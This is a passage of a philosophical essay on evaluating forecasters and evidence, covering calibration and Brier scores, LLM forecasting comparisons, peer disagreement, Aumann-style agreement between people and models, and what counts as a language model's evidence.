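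If a forecaster is not calibrated, we replace t − x in S(t) with t − r(x), because the user still decides by the stated forecast x, but her payoff depends on r(x), how often it actually rains after that forecast.

Their rain example compares a calibrated forecaster who always says 50 per cent with one who is slightly miscalibrated but much better informed. It again rains on half the days. On 99 per cent of days, the second forecaster says 100 or 0 per cent and is right. On the rest, the forecast is 49 per cent when the true frequency is 51, or 51 when it is 49. For every decision, following the second forecaster is at least as good as following the first.

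Feng and colleagues also say that someone who forecasts 99 per cent before every wet day and 1 per cent before every dry day would be worse than the constant forecaster for some decisions. This seems to be a mistake, given those numbers. At any ticket price between 1p and 99p, a user who follows this forecaster makes the right trade every day. At other prices, the user makes the same trades as someone told 50 per cent.

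One of their proofs gives a better illustration of harmful miscalibration. Suppose a forecaster gives a 51 per cent chance of rain before every dry day and 49 per cent before every wet day. These forecasts barely differ from a constant 50 per cent, but anyone who uses them to trade tickets at 50p loses 50p every day. The refinement part of the forecaster's Brier score is zero, the best possible, and an onlooker who studied the record could predict the weather perfectly by reversing the forecasts. The gap therefore measures how useful forecasts are at face value. We should relabel two agents' forecasts before comparing what the agents know.

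Feng and colleagues tested four language models (GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Qwen-Plus) on ten kinds of event involving rain or the price of Bitcoin. More capable models have since been released, so the results mainly illustrate the method. Comparing the six pairs of models on each kind of event gave 60 comparisons. Exact rankings, in which one model is at least as good as the other for every decision, were rare. Approximate rankings were much more common. In more than 80 per cent of comparisons at least one of the two gaps was no more than about 0.05, and in nearly all it was no more than 0.1.

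In one test of rain forecasts, the usual measures ranked Gemini and Qwen differently. Gemini had the better Brier score (0.232 against 0.252), but Qwen had the smaller average calibration error (0.358 against 0.365). Gemini's gap over Qwen was 0.215, while Qwen's gap over Gemini was 0.082, so Gemini was the safer choice for someone who did not know what decisions would depend on the forecasts.

This doesn't show that Gemini had better information about rain. An average of squares is at least the square of the average, so the calibration part accounts for at least 0.365² = 0.133 of Gemini's Brier score and 0.358² = 0.128 of Qwen's. That is more than half of each score, and relabelling might have removed much of it. Without relabelling, Qwen's forecasts scored slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50 per cent, which always scores 0.25.

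Relabelling also has risks when the true frequencies are unknown. Replacing each forecast with the true frequency of the event can't, in principle, harm any user, but without those frequencies the correction has to be estimated from past cases. Feng and colleagues applied six standard methods of doing this. One of them, temperature scaling, adjusts all of a model's forecasts with a single parameter, and in nearly half of cases it made the forecasts worse for some decision by more than 0.05.

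### What a record of predictions can show

All these comparisons need many resolved cases. B says 0.7 on half of days, and after 20 such days the observed frequency of rain has a standard error of about 0.10, which is too large to tell whether the true frequency is 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. The gap of 0.12 between A's Brier score and B's has a standard error of about 0.10 after ten days and 0.03 after a hundred, if their errors are independent. Feng and colleagues' method needs about four times as many cases to halve the error in its estimate of the informativeness gap.

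Small samples also make refinement look better than it is. If a forecaster never uses the same number twice, each bin contains a single day, so its rain frequency is either 0% or 100%. The refinement part is then zero even if she chose her numbers at random. We can avoid this by putting similar forecasts in the same bin, but then the result depends on the width of the bins.

Even a long record shows only how informative an agent's predictions are on average, not how well supported a particular belief is. Emily is better informed than Jacob, but his evidence gave more support to the belief that the next ball would be blue. Similarly, A is more useful than C to most stallholders, but when C says 0, it is certain to stay dry, and A is never that sure. A record can still help us use a particular forecast. DeGroot defines an expert as someone whose probability you would adopt as your own. If A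 is calibrated, someone with no other information should adopt A's 0.9, assuming that today is like the other days on which A said 0.9.

The result also depends on which cases we group together. Suppose it rains on 90 per cent of winter days and 10 per cent of summer days, and the two seasons are equally long. Someone who only looks at the calendar can forecast a 0.9 chance of rain all winter and 0.1 all summer, and will have the same record as A over the year. But her forecast never changes within the winter, so it can't help anyone pick out the dry days. A forecaster with a little skill at picking them out would beat her if we counted only winter days. In the same way, an agent can raise its score on a test that mixes easy and hard questions by recognising which are easy.

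Grouping outcomes can hide differences too. DeGroot and Fienberg note that a forecaster who is calibrated for "rain" and "no rain" may not be calibrated when we divide rain into light and heavy. If one calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as another on the detailed outcomes, the same is true after we combine outcomes. DeGroot and Fienberg could not find conditions on the yes-or-no comparisons that would guarantee that one forecaster is at least as refined as another on the detailed outcomes.

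Forecasters' scores are also comparable only if their cases are equally uncertain. Bröcker separates the part of a score that depends only on how uncertain the outcomes are. In a desert where it rains on 5 per cent of days, someone who forecasts a 5 per cent chance of rain every day has a Brier score of 0.0475. That is better than A's 0.09, though the constant forecast contains no information about which days will be wet. Two doctors' scores can differ for the same reason if one sees mostly straightforward cases.

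A record can also make an agent look worse informed than she is. A forecast is a garbling of the evidence behind it, because it reduces everything the forecaster knows to one number. If she has excellent charts but reads them badly, or rounds every forecast to 0.3 or 0.7, her predictions may be no more refined than B's. The ranking therefore depends on both how good an agent's evidence is and how well she uses it to sort cases, and we cannot separate the two without some other way to find out what she knows.

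### What a less informed forecaster can add

It is tempting to think that someone who can hear A has no use for B, since B's signal is a garbling of A's. DeGroot and Fienberg show that this doesn't follow. B's forecast adds nothing to A's exactly when

P(rain | A says x and B says y) = P(rain | A says x)

for every pair of forecasts that occurs. If this condition holds, A is at least as well informed as B. But A can be better informed than B without meeting the condition.

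Suppose B hears A's forecast every evening and adds noise to it by spinning a wheel. B's forecast then adds no information to A's. Now suppose B has never heard of A and uses different instruments, so that their errors are independent among wet days and among dry days. When A says 0.9 and B says 0.7, the odds of rain are 9 × 7/3 = 21, a probability of 0.95. When A says 0.9 and B says 0.3, the odds are 9 × 3/7, or about 3.9, a probability of 0.79. Using both forecasts gives an average Brier score of 0.084, compared with 0.09 for A's alone.

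A's and B's separate records are the same in both versions. A can mimic B in both, because A only has to match how often B gives each number on wet days and on dry days, not what B says on a particular evening. To find out whether B's forecasts add anything to A's, we need a joint record of what both said about the same days.

In an extreme case from DeGroot, two calibrated experts each give an event a probability of either 1/4 or 3/4. Both say 1/4 in one case out of sixteen, both say 3/4 in nine, and they disagree in the other six. The event happens exactly when they agree. It happens a quarter of the time when a given expert says 1/4 and three quarters of the time when that expert says 3/4, so neither expert is very informative alone. But a person who hears both always knows whether the event will happen. *Diversity, Disagreement, and Information Aggregation* (Cheng and Börgers, 2024) studies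 this effect in general, examining how informative two experts are together when only the relation between their signals varies.

How to combine two forecasts also depends on that relation. If A says 0.9 and B says 0.7, a simple average gives 0.8, which is lower than the correct probability in both versions of the story. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent decision making*, instead multiply the probabilities that several language models give to each answer and rescale the products to sum to 1. For A and B, this gives

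(0.9 × 0.7) / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3) ≈ 0.95,

which is right if their errors are independent. If B only adds noise to A's forecast, the right figure is 0.9 and the product is overconfident. Zhang and colleagues expect the same overconfidence when models have overlapping training data. Even so, their method did better than existing ways of making models vote or debate on six sets of multiple-choice questions. They also show that the result of any vote or debate is a garbling of all the models' information taken together, so it cannot be more informative than that information.

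A source that is better for every decision may not be better for someone who has other information. A listener who already hears A every evening gains nothing from hearing A again, but she may gain from hearing B. Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2024), in *Comparisons of Signals*, identify when one signal is more valuable whatever the user's aims and other signals. Each message of the better signal must either settle the question or reveal the other signal's message. A's forecast of 0.9 neither settles whether it will rain nor reveals B's forecast. Unless A can settle whether it will rain, A can replace B for every listener only if A's forecast reveals B's, in which case A's information includes B's, as Emily's included Jacob's.

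## Disagreement, and evidence that people cannot share

Comparing two forecasters is harder for one of them than for an onlooker who has made no forecast. Suppose a doctor puts the chance that a tumour is malignant at 75 per cent, and a colleague who has studied the same file puts it at 40 per cent. To decide whether her colleague has misread the file, the doctor has to rely on the same abilities she used to read it, and his opinion is now part of her evidence.

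### More evidence or better judgment

Another person's opinion can deserve attention because she has more evidence or because she judges evidence better. The philosopher Ned Hall calls someone we trust for her information a *database expert* and someone we trust for her judgment an *analyst expert*. A patient with an injured ankle knows more than her physician about where it hurts and how it bent. But as Eder and Brössel observe in *Evidence of Evidence as Higher-Order Evidence*, the physician rarely adopts her patient's opinion of what is wrong. She asks for the patient's evidence and judges it herself.

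We can also trust someone's judgment completely while knowing that she lacks some of our information. In an example from Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, a forecaster gives a 5 per cent chance of rain, but you have secretly been seeding the clouds. You should adopt the credence she would have if she knew about the seeding. If Q is her credence function and X is your extra information, then

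P(rain | her credences are Q) = Q(rain | X).

If she thinks clouds seeded like this bring rain 60 per cent of the time, your credence should be 0.6.

Your *epistemic peer* on a question is someone who is as well informed about it as you are and as good at judging the evidence. According to Feldman and Warfield (2010), in *Disagreement*, philosophers usually idealise further by assuming that peers share all their evidence, which rarely if ever happens. Elga instead defines peers by their chance of error. You count someone as your peer on a question if you think, before considering it, that the two of you are equally likely to be mistaken if you disagree.

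If two peers share all their evidence, any claim has the same support for both of them, as long as support is judged by the same standard. If they hold opposite beliefs, we can still ask which belief their shared evidence supports, and whether the disagreement itself changes the answer.

### The equal weight view

Five friends agree to add a 20 per cent tip to a restaurant bill and split the total equally. Two of them work out each person's share in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right equally often. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, thinks that both should now give the two answers roughly equal credence.

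A short calculation supports him. Suppose each friend gets such sums right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the other. The probability that the first is right and the second wrong is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, and the reverse is just as probable. Both are wrong with probability 0.0025. If two wrong answers always differ, the probability of a disagreement is 0.0975. When the friends disagree, the probability that a given friend is right is then 0.0475/0.0975, or about 0.49. If both friends were right 99 per cent of the time, this probability would be almost 0.50. High reliability therefore gives neither friend a reason to prefer her own answer.

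On the *equal weight view*, a person should give a peer's opinion as much weight as her own. If one peer has a credence of 0.8 and another has 0.2, both should usually move to 0.5.

Some philosophers reply that a peer's wrong answer shows that she made a mistake this time, so she no longer deserves equal trust. Christensen agrees that the disagreement is evidence of her mistake, but says it is equally evidence of one's own. If two watches with equally good records show 4:10 and 4:20, it makes no difference which one I am wearing. He also imagines two forecasters with equal records who ask in advance what they should think if one says 55 per cent and the other says 45. Each should say that both would be equally likely to have made the error. When the disagreement happens, each finds their own argument convincing, but both expected this, so it gives them no reason to change that judgement.

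Christensen concludes that we should explain a disagreement without relying on the reasoning in dispute. This does not require giving every answer equal weight. If the friend had said each share was $450, more than the whole bill, we could dismiss her answer. Christensen points out that we would not need to rely on our own sum to do so, because checking a share against the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and she has probably not done it. Elga handles a similar case by asking what we would have thought beforehand about a disagreement in which the other person's answer seemed absurd. If she finds our answer equally absurd, and each side has sometimes been right in such disputes, equal weight is again reasonable.

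Christensen argues that being very certain $450 is wrong does not by itself explain why it is easy to dismiss. He imagines a lottery of a million tickets, each with three numbers to add up. I add the numbers on my friend's ticket and find that she has lost. She adds them and announces that she has won. Before she spoke, I was more than 99.9999 per cent sure that she had lost, but I should now be far less sure.

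Suppose each of us makes an addition error 1 per cent of the time, and a wrong sum is equally likely to be any of a million numbers. Assuming she isn't joking, her announcement is about 100 million times as probable if the ticket won as if it lost. The initial odds were a million to one against her winning, so her announcement changes them to about 100 to 1 that she won. My sum is about 100 times as probable if the ticket lost as if it won, so the odds return to roughly even.

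### Objections to equal weight

The equal weight view seems to require people to suspend judgment on almost every controversial question, since most of us have well-informed friends on both sides. Elga calls this the problem of spinelessness. He answers that people who disagree about euthanasia, for example, usually disagree about many connected questions too. Someone who sets aside only her reasoning about euthanasia may still think, based on her views on the other questions, that her opponents are more likely to be wrong, so she does not count them as peers. But her opponents can reason the same way about her. Elga's reply explains how people may keep their convictions, but it gives an onlooker no reason to think that either side is better supported.

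Another objection applies the equal weight view to itself. *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* points out that peers disagree about the view, so anyone who accepts it should be less than certain of it. The paper argues that the view's advice then becomes incoherent in many cases. Elga later accepted that a completely general version is incoherent. In his chapter of Feldman and Warfield's book, he recommends moving towards one's peers on subjects other than disagreement. This exception avoids the incoherence, but it makes the view less attractive to anyone who accepted it because all competent opinions seemed to deserve the same treatment.

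Permissivism also challenges the equal weight view. If my credence of 0.7 and your slightly lower one are both reasonable, and we both knew this all along, learning that we differ seems to give neither of us a reason to change our credence. Christensen replies with an example of two doctors who weigh the same evidence differently. The first gives a diagnosis a probability of 65 per cent and the second gives it 35 per cent, and only that diagnosis would call for an excruciating treatment. Christensen thinks it would be wrong for the first doctor to order the treatment while admitting that the second doctor's opinion is just as well supported.

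### The total evidence view

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant. If two people with the same evidence have credences of 0.8 and 0.2, then on the equal weight view both should move to 0.5, whether the evidence supports 0.2 or 0.8. In another of his cases, the evidence supports 0.3, but two people misread it and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. Splitting the difference brings them to 0.8, and it is hard to believe that averaging two mistakes makes this credence reasonable.

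A defender of splitting the difference could say that it is necessary for a reasonable opinion but not sufficient, because one must also have judged the original evidence correctly. Kelly finds this odd because, in the first case, only one of the two people would be reasonable, even though both end up with the same evidence and the same credence of 0.5. But two people can have equal support for a belief and still differ in how well they responded to their evidence. So this part of his argument is weaker than the case of the two mistakes.

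Kelly instead argues that what peers should believe depends on both their original evidence and the fact that they responded to it differently (the *total evidence view*). Their responses are *higher-order evidence*, which is evidence about what one's evidence supports or how well one has judged it. His main example is a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture. She shows the proof to her colleagues one at a time, and each independently examines it and judges it unsound. Although the proof is correct, she should become less certain. Even the first colleague's verdict should lower her confidence a little, because otherwise she could ignore each later verdict for the same reason. But one colleague's mistake does not cancel the support she has from the proof, which is about as strong as evidence can be.

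According to Kelly, two equal and opposite opinions still affect what it is reasonable to believe, because adding them to the original evidence makes a larger share of the total favour suspending judgment. This explanation is doubtful, since on the rule for adding strengths, two equal and opposite reports leave the odds unchanged. A better explanation is that the disagreement is a sign that the evidence is hard to read. The opinions matter because nobody can be sure of having read the evidence correctly. They would add nothing for someone who could see exactly what the original evidence supports, because each opinion depends on the truth only through that evidence.

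Elga argues against giving one's own opinion extra weight, even when it is correct. Two friends who think they are equally good judges watch a long series of horse races. They often disagree about who won, and nobody tells them the results. Suppose one of them is 70 per cent confident in her own verdict each time they disagree. After a hundred disagreements, she should expect to have been right in about seventy and conclude that she is the better judge. Elga thinks it would be absurd for her to conclude this, even if she did judge the races better, because she has checked only how often they disagreed.

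The argument is convincing for horse races, where the friends have little to go on except how the finish looked to each of them. Kelly can agree, since he thinks opinions count for most when there is little other evidence. But the mathematician can recheck a proof line by line, which gives her more evidence than a count of disagreements.

If support is a relation between total evidence and a claim, Kelly must be right that the doctors' file still counts after they compare opinions. But how far a doctor can rely on the file depends on how well she can tell what it supports. Two friends who have done a quick sum and haven't checked it are practically in the position Christensen describes.

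### Evidence that someone else has evidence

Most people who disagree don't have the same evidence. Richard Feldman imagines two detectives, one with strong evidence against a suspect called Lefty and the other with equally strong evidence against Righty. When each learns that the other has such evidence, both should suspend judgment, even if neither hears the details. Feldman's slogan is that "evidence of evidence is evidence".

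If "evidence for" means "raises the probability of", the slogan "evidence of evidence is evidence" is false, as Fitelson showed. Eder and Brössel discuss a version of his counterexample in which someone draws a playing card and Manuel knows which card it is. You learn only that it is black. This doubles the probability that Manuel knows it is the ace of spades, from 1/52 to 1/26, and that knowledge would be conclusive evidence that the card is an ace. So you have evidence that Manuel has evidence for an ace. Yet the probability of an ace is still 1/13, because learning that the card is black also rules out the possibility that Manuel knows it is a red ace.

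Eder and Brössel repair the principle by defining evidence of evidence more narrowly. It must be information that another person has evidence you lack, and that this evidence makes her credence in the claim higher than yours. They also assume that all the evidence is true, and that you both know you would draw the same conclusions from the same evidence. Under these conditions, the principle always holds if the other person has all your evidence and more, and you should adopt her credence. For example, if Jacob learns only that Emily, who saw all his draws from the urn and more, has a credence of 0.67 in blue, he should lower his own from 0.96 to 0.67.

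If each person has evidence the other lacks, the combined support depends on how the two bodies of evidence are related. Eder and Brössel describe two referees who each read half of a report on a research project and both conclude that the project has gone well. If the halves are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so after comparing notes both referees should be more confident than either was alone, which could not happen if they averaged their opinions.

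Other evidence can make the principle fail. In Eder and Brössel's last example, a detective, Melina, has good evidence against Lefty and knows that the chief of police is secretly having an affair with him. A colleague who worked with the chief then reports that they have found evidence against Righty. Melina should not change her mind, because she would expect the chief to produce evidence against Righty if Lefty were guilty. Her response should depend on how strong the colleague's evidence is given everything she already knows, and she may be unable to work this out without learning what that evidence is.

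### An insight one cannot put into words

Melina could ask to see the colleague's evidence. Peter van Inwagen, in his chapter of Feldman and Warfield's book, considers evidence that its owner could not share even if asked. Van Inwagen believes that free will is incompatible with determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. The philosopher David Lewis believed they are compatible. The two discussed the question at length, and van Inwagen is certain that Lewis understood every argument that he himself knew. Van Inwagen won't call either Lewis or himself irrational.

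The two philosophers could both be rational if van Inwagen had some evidence that Lewis lacked. Van Inwagen notes that people sometimes seem to have evidence they can't express. He can tell that his wife is angry when nobody else can, and cannot explain how. Mathematicians are sometimes sure of a theorem before they find a proof. Perhaps an accident of van Inwagen's brain lets him see that one proposition follows from another, although he cannot say how. Lewis would be just as capable in general but would lack this one insight.

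Van Inwagen finds the idea tempting but hard to believe, because he rejects many philosophical views that able colleagues hold. If the same feature of his brain gives him the insight every time, it begins to look like general superiority. If a different accident explains each case, it is a remarkable coincidence that all of them happened to him. If there are twenty such disputes, and in each the lucky accident is equally likely to fall on either side, the chance that all twenty favour him is less than one in a million.

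Lewis could have claimed an insight too. Suppose people have a strong sense of seeing the answer in 90 per cent of the cases where they are right and 30 per cent of the cases where they are wrong. Van Inwagen's sense of insight then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of his view. If Lewis had the same sense about the opposite view, and the two insights are independent given which view is right, the ratios cancel. Van Inwagen can then prefer his own insight only if he has a further reason to trust it more than Lewis's.

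One reply is that people cannot rely on another person's intuitions as directly as they rely on their own. Feldman and Warfield report that Ralph Wedgwood defends a view like this about moral disagreement, holding that it is rational to have a fundamental trust in one's own moral intuitions and impossible to have the same trust in anyone else's. Christensen's example of two calculating prodigies is a problem for extending this view to other subjects. Each can just "see" whether an eight-digit number is prime, with great and equal accuracy, and each knows the other's record. When a number seems prime to one and not to the other, Christensen thinks both should become less confident, even though neither can feel the other's insight.

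Another reply is that two insights can feel alike without being equally good. Kelly points out that a person may feel just as certain when she reasons badly as when she reasons well. On Williamson's view that evidence is what one knows, van Inwagen might have better evidence than Lewis if his insight gave him knowledge. But the same is true of Lewis, so this reply shows only that one of them could have better evidence, and doesn't help either of them decide which.

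The symmetry would end if one person had a better record of judgment. A person whose unexplained judgments usually turn out to be right has evidence worth relying on. Mathematicians can test their hunches because someone often finds a proof later, and a husband who senses that his wife is angry can ask her. Disputes about free will have produced no agreed answers to check hunches against, so we have little reason to credit either side with a private insight.

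### Agreement by exchanging credences

Evidence that nobody can put into words may still affect a person's confidence, which she can report. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two people start from the same prior and their credences in a claim are *common knowledge*, those credences must be equal, so the two people cannot "agree to disagree". Common knowledge means that both know the two credences, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

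To prove this, let M be the set of possibilities that their common knowledge leaves open, and let a and b be the first and second person's credences in H. The first person's credence would be a given any evidence she might have within M, so averaging over the possibilities gives P(H | M) = a. The same reasoning for the second person gives P(H | M) = b, so a = b.

Aumann's theorem does not explain how credences become common knowledge. In 1982 John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that people can make their credences common knowledge by taking turns to state them, revising by Bayes' rule after each statement. If each person has only finitely many possible bodies of evidence, they reach the same credence after finitely many statements.

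For example, someone picks a number from 1 to 9 at random, and Vera and Paul want to know whether it is either 3 or 4. Vera learns which of the groups 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 contains the number, and Paul learns which of 1–4, 5–8 and 9 contains it. The number is 1. Both know how the game works, but neither tells the other which group they learned.

| Speaker | Credence in "3 or 4" | Numbers the statement newly rules out |
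|---|---|---|
| Vera | 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 |
| Paul | 1/2 | 5, 6 |
| Vera | 1/3 | 4 |
| Paul | 1/3 | none |

Vera's first statement rules out 7, 8 and 9, because she would have said 0 if she had learned that the number was in that group. Paul learns something new when she repeats 1/3, because if her group had been 4–6, she would have learned from his answer that the number was 4 and changed her credence to 1. They finish with the credence they would have reached by pooling their evidence, though neither has told the other what that evidence was.

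The result requires both people to have the same prior, report honestly and reason perfectly. Each must also know what evidence the other might have received and what each statement would mean in every case. Van Inwagen and Lewis did not meet these conditions, and a permissivist will deny that reasonable people must share a prior. If two people still disagree after stating their credences many times, at least one condition has not been met, but the theorem does not show which one, or whose belief is better supported.

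### Agreement that leaves evidence unused

Even when all the assumptions hold, two people can agree without having used all their evidence. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins. Vera sees only the first coin, Paul sees only the second, and they want to know whether the coins match. Whether Vera sees heads or tails, the probability that Paul's coin matches hers is 0.5. The same is true for Paul, so they agree, even though combining their observations would tell them whether the coins match.

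Both therefore say 0.5. Each would have said 0.5 whatever they saw, so neither learns anything, however often they repeat it. Their credences are common knowledge from the start and, as Aumann's theorem requires, equal. Yet together they have conclusive evidence. If Vera said "heads" instead of "0.5", Paul would know whether the coins match.

The deadlock depends on the coins being exactly fair. If Paul's coin has a 0.51 chance of landing heads, Vera says 0.51 when she sees heads and 0.49 when she sees tails. Paul can then work out what she saw, and his next credence is 1 or 0. But people seldom report their credences so precisely. If Vera rounds hers to the nearest tenth, she says 0.5 in both cases, and the deadlock returns.

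The example also shows a limit to what we can learn by comparing support. Before Vera and Paul talk, the belief that the coins match has exactly the same support for each of them, and neither has any reason to defer to the other. They can still learn from each other, but someone who saw only that their credences were equal might not realize this.

### Agreement between a person and a model

Real people and computer programs can't meet Aumann's assumptions. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Natalie Collina, Surbhi Goel, Varun Gupta and Aaron Roth, 2024) replaces them with weaker ones. In its basic procedure, a model makes a prediction and a person either agrees or states her own estimate. The model revises its prediction, the person may revise hers, and they continue until their estimates are close enough. Each party's predictions must be calibrated over many cases, even among only those cases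 in which the other party has just made a particular prediction. The parties don't need a common prior, or any prior.

To see why this leads to agreement, suppose a model and a person forecast rain every day, and on some days the model forecasts 0.6 and the person responds with 0.8. If she meets the condition, it rains on 80 per cent of those days. Her average squared error is then 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, while the model's is 0.16 + (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.20. Each time one party corrects the other, the Brier score of the latest forecasts, which is their average squared error over all days, falls by the average squared size of the correction.

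Whenever the forecasts differ by more than 0.1 on more than a tenth of days, the next round lowers the Brier score by at least 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001. The score starts no higher than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so there can be at most 1,000 such rounds. After that, the forecasts are within 0.1 of each other on at least nine days in ten.

A person who ignores the model will usually fail the condition, because the model's forecast would then help predict when she is wrong. The guarantee also applies to averages over a long series of similar cases, so it cannot settle a single dispute about a defendant's guilt or about free will, where there is no such series. In another version of the procedure, the person only has to say which action she would now take.

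A person can agree with the model without having used everything the two of them know. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025), by the same researchers with Ira Globus-Harris and Mirah Shi, studies when the final predictions are nearly as good as those of the best rule, within a given class, that uses both parties' information. Neither party has to reveal that information, so the method can work even if neither could understand the other's data. The guarantee requires, roughly, that whenever a rule using both parties' information can beat a constant prediction, a rule using only one party's information can beat it too. The two fair coins don't meet this condition, because a rule that uses both coins is always right, while a rule that uses only one does no better than a constant prediction of 0.5.

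## What counts as a learned system's evidence

To judge how well supported a model's belief is, we have to know what the model's evidence is. The procedures that bring a person and a model to agreement don't require this, because they need only calibrated predictions over many cases. Suppose a user asks a language model which country Carleton College is in, and the model answers "the United States". Its training text contained this fact, but the model cannot identify where it appeared, and the question contains no evidence for or against the answer. It is unclear what, if anything, supports the answer.

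### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every *token* (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The probabilities depend on the model's *parameters*, which are billions of adjustable numbers. As Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), engineers first train the model on an enormous collection of websites, books and other text. A program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Engineers then train the model further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its answers.

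After training, the parameters normally stay fixed, and the model no longer has access to the training text. When a user types a question, a program randomly picks the next token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Everything in the text so far can affect the next token, including the user's question (the *prompt*), any documents a search tool has retrieved, and any reasoning the model has already written.

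A model's parameters are not a copy of its training text. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) report in *OLMoTrace* that the training text of one open model, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, ran to 4.6 trillion tokens. The model has about 32 billion parameters, so that is more than 140 tokens per parameter. Models memorise some passages word for word, but Millière and Buckner point out that their capacity to do so is limited.

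### Training text, parameters or prompt

The model's evidence might be its training text. If hundreds of reliable pages placed Carleton College in the United States, they help to explain why the model answers correctly. This view treats the model as Goldman treats Sally, who has forgotten where she read that broccoli is healthy. It distinguishes a model trained on encyclopaedias from one trained on hoaxes, even if both ended up with the same parameters. But the model cannot consult its training text. If one page said that the college had moved to Canada, and training left no trace of that page, the page cannot affect any answer. The most useful account of people's evidence counted only what someone can easily bring to mind. By that standard, most training text is not evidence for the model.

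A model can still use whatever its parameters retain. According to Millière and Buckner, an internal state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the system uses the information. Researchers test for the information by training a *probe*, a simple classifier, to read it from the model's internal activity. They test for use by altering the activity and checking whether the output changes. For example, a model has to choose "are" over "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". If erasing the information that the subject is plural makes the model choose "is", the model was using that information. Similar tests might find a record of Carleton's location.

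But this record may simply be the model's belief, and a belief cannot be evidence for itself. Feldman and Conee avoid this problem for Sally by counting the conscious quality of her recollection as evidence, but a model may have nothing similar. We could instead cite the fact that training usually produces correct beliefs about such facts. That is good evidence for an onlooker who knows about the training, but the model itself may not have it.

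The prompt is the easiest candidate to work with, because we can list what it contains. If the user pastes in the college's address, the model has evidence in the ordinary sense. If the user only asks the question, the answer has almost no support on this view. The same is true of nearly everything else a model answers from memory, however reliable those answers are. A prompt also cannot support anything by itself, because what a model can get from it depends on the model's training, just as a page in Hungarian is of little use to a reader who knows no Hungarian.

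We can combine the prompt and the parameters using Eder's formula R(p | T), with the prompt as the evidence T and the parameters determining the reasoning commitments R. A fact learned in training then works like Kate's Beta(90, 10) prior. To find out whether it was based on evidence, we would have to check the training text.

The choice of what to count as evidence can reverse a comparison. Suppose one model was trained on a hundred independent pages about Carleton and receives only the question. Another was trained on none, but its user has pasted one page into the prompt. The first model's answer is better supported if training text counts, and the second's is better supported if only the prompt counts. If we count both the prompt and what the parameters retain, the ranking depends on how much the first model retained from the hundred pages. This last option is closest to how we treat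 people, but it is the hardest to apply.

### Whether a model has beliefs to support

A model might also have no evidence at all, because it has no beliefs or because its words mean nothing. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that all words need a speaker's intentions to have a meaning, and that language models lack those intentions. For example, if Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", her intention determines whether "bat" means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. If this is right, a model's answer "the United States" expresses no claim that evidence could support.

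Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples are less persuasive when a model is answering a question, because the user's words may already have settled what the answer is about. Other philosophers, whom Millière and Buckner survey, hold that a model's words can refer to things because human writers used the same words to refer to them. Similarly, a person can use the name "Aristotle" to refer to Aristotle without having met him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain knowledge from a model's outputs, so even on their view an onlooker can ask how far an output supports a claim.

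Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, holds that models reliably pass on information whose basis people have already established, and that the only kind of justification they lack is a reflective grasp of that basis. This description fits the answer about Carleton College. Most people who know where the college is could not justify that belief in detail either, though Hila would expect them to have judged whether their source was reliable. The description fits less well when a model works through a document or a calculation before answering.

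*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) argues that scientists who attribute credences to models usually mean this literally, and that models may plausibly have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. Some of that evidence comes from probes that can tell true statements from false ones better than chance. Keeling and Street argue that this shows only that the model contains information about truth. If a model had desires that happened to be stronger for true statements, a probe could be detecting those rather than credences. Even if the probe detected a belief-like state, that state might not come in degrees, as credences do.

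They also argue that, even if models have credences, the usual methods may not measure them accurately. Researchers may ask a model how confident it is, ask the same question many times and count the answers, or look up the probability of the token "Yes". A single reported figure is one random draw from the figures the model could have given, and the counts depend on *temperature*, a setting the user controls. If a model gives "Yes" three times the probability of "No" at a temperature of 1, and these are the only possible answers, the odds at temperature T are 3 raised to the power 1/T. The share of "Yes" answers is then 90 per cent at a temperature of 0.5, 75 per cent at 1 and 63 per cent at 2, although the model's parameters are the same.

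Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, together with a sampling method that leaves the probabilities unchanged. This removes the distortion but does not explain why the share of answers should match a credence. Using the probability of "Yes" has a further problem, because tokens are not claims. Suppose the probabilities of the next token are:

- "Yes": 0.50
- "Absolutely": 0.10
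- "No": 0.20
- "Probably": 0.15
- "Triangle": 0.05

The model's credence might be 0.50, or 0.60 if we add "Absolutely", or 0.60/0.80 = 0.75 if we consider only tokens that affirm or deny. All three figures leave out "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim. Rewording the question can also change all the probabilities.

Random variation in the reports is not a serious objection on its own, since we can still learn something about the temperature from a noisy thermometer. A more serious objection is that no account connects these numbers to a credence. But comparing support doesn't require a credence, because the comparison concerns evidence, not confidence. A user can also rely on a calibrated number whether or not it measures a belief.

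### Tracing an answer to its training text

If training text matters, we could look for the documents behind an answer. Liu and colleagues' system, OLMoTrace, searches all the training text of three open models for passages that match an answer word for word. It keeps the matches that are longest and contain the least common words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. In a test on 98 conversations, this took about 4.5 seconds per answer. In one example, OLMoTrace matched a model's statement that Seattle's Space Needle dates from the 1962 World's Fair to web pages with the same wording.

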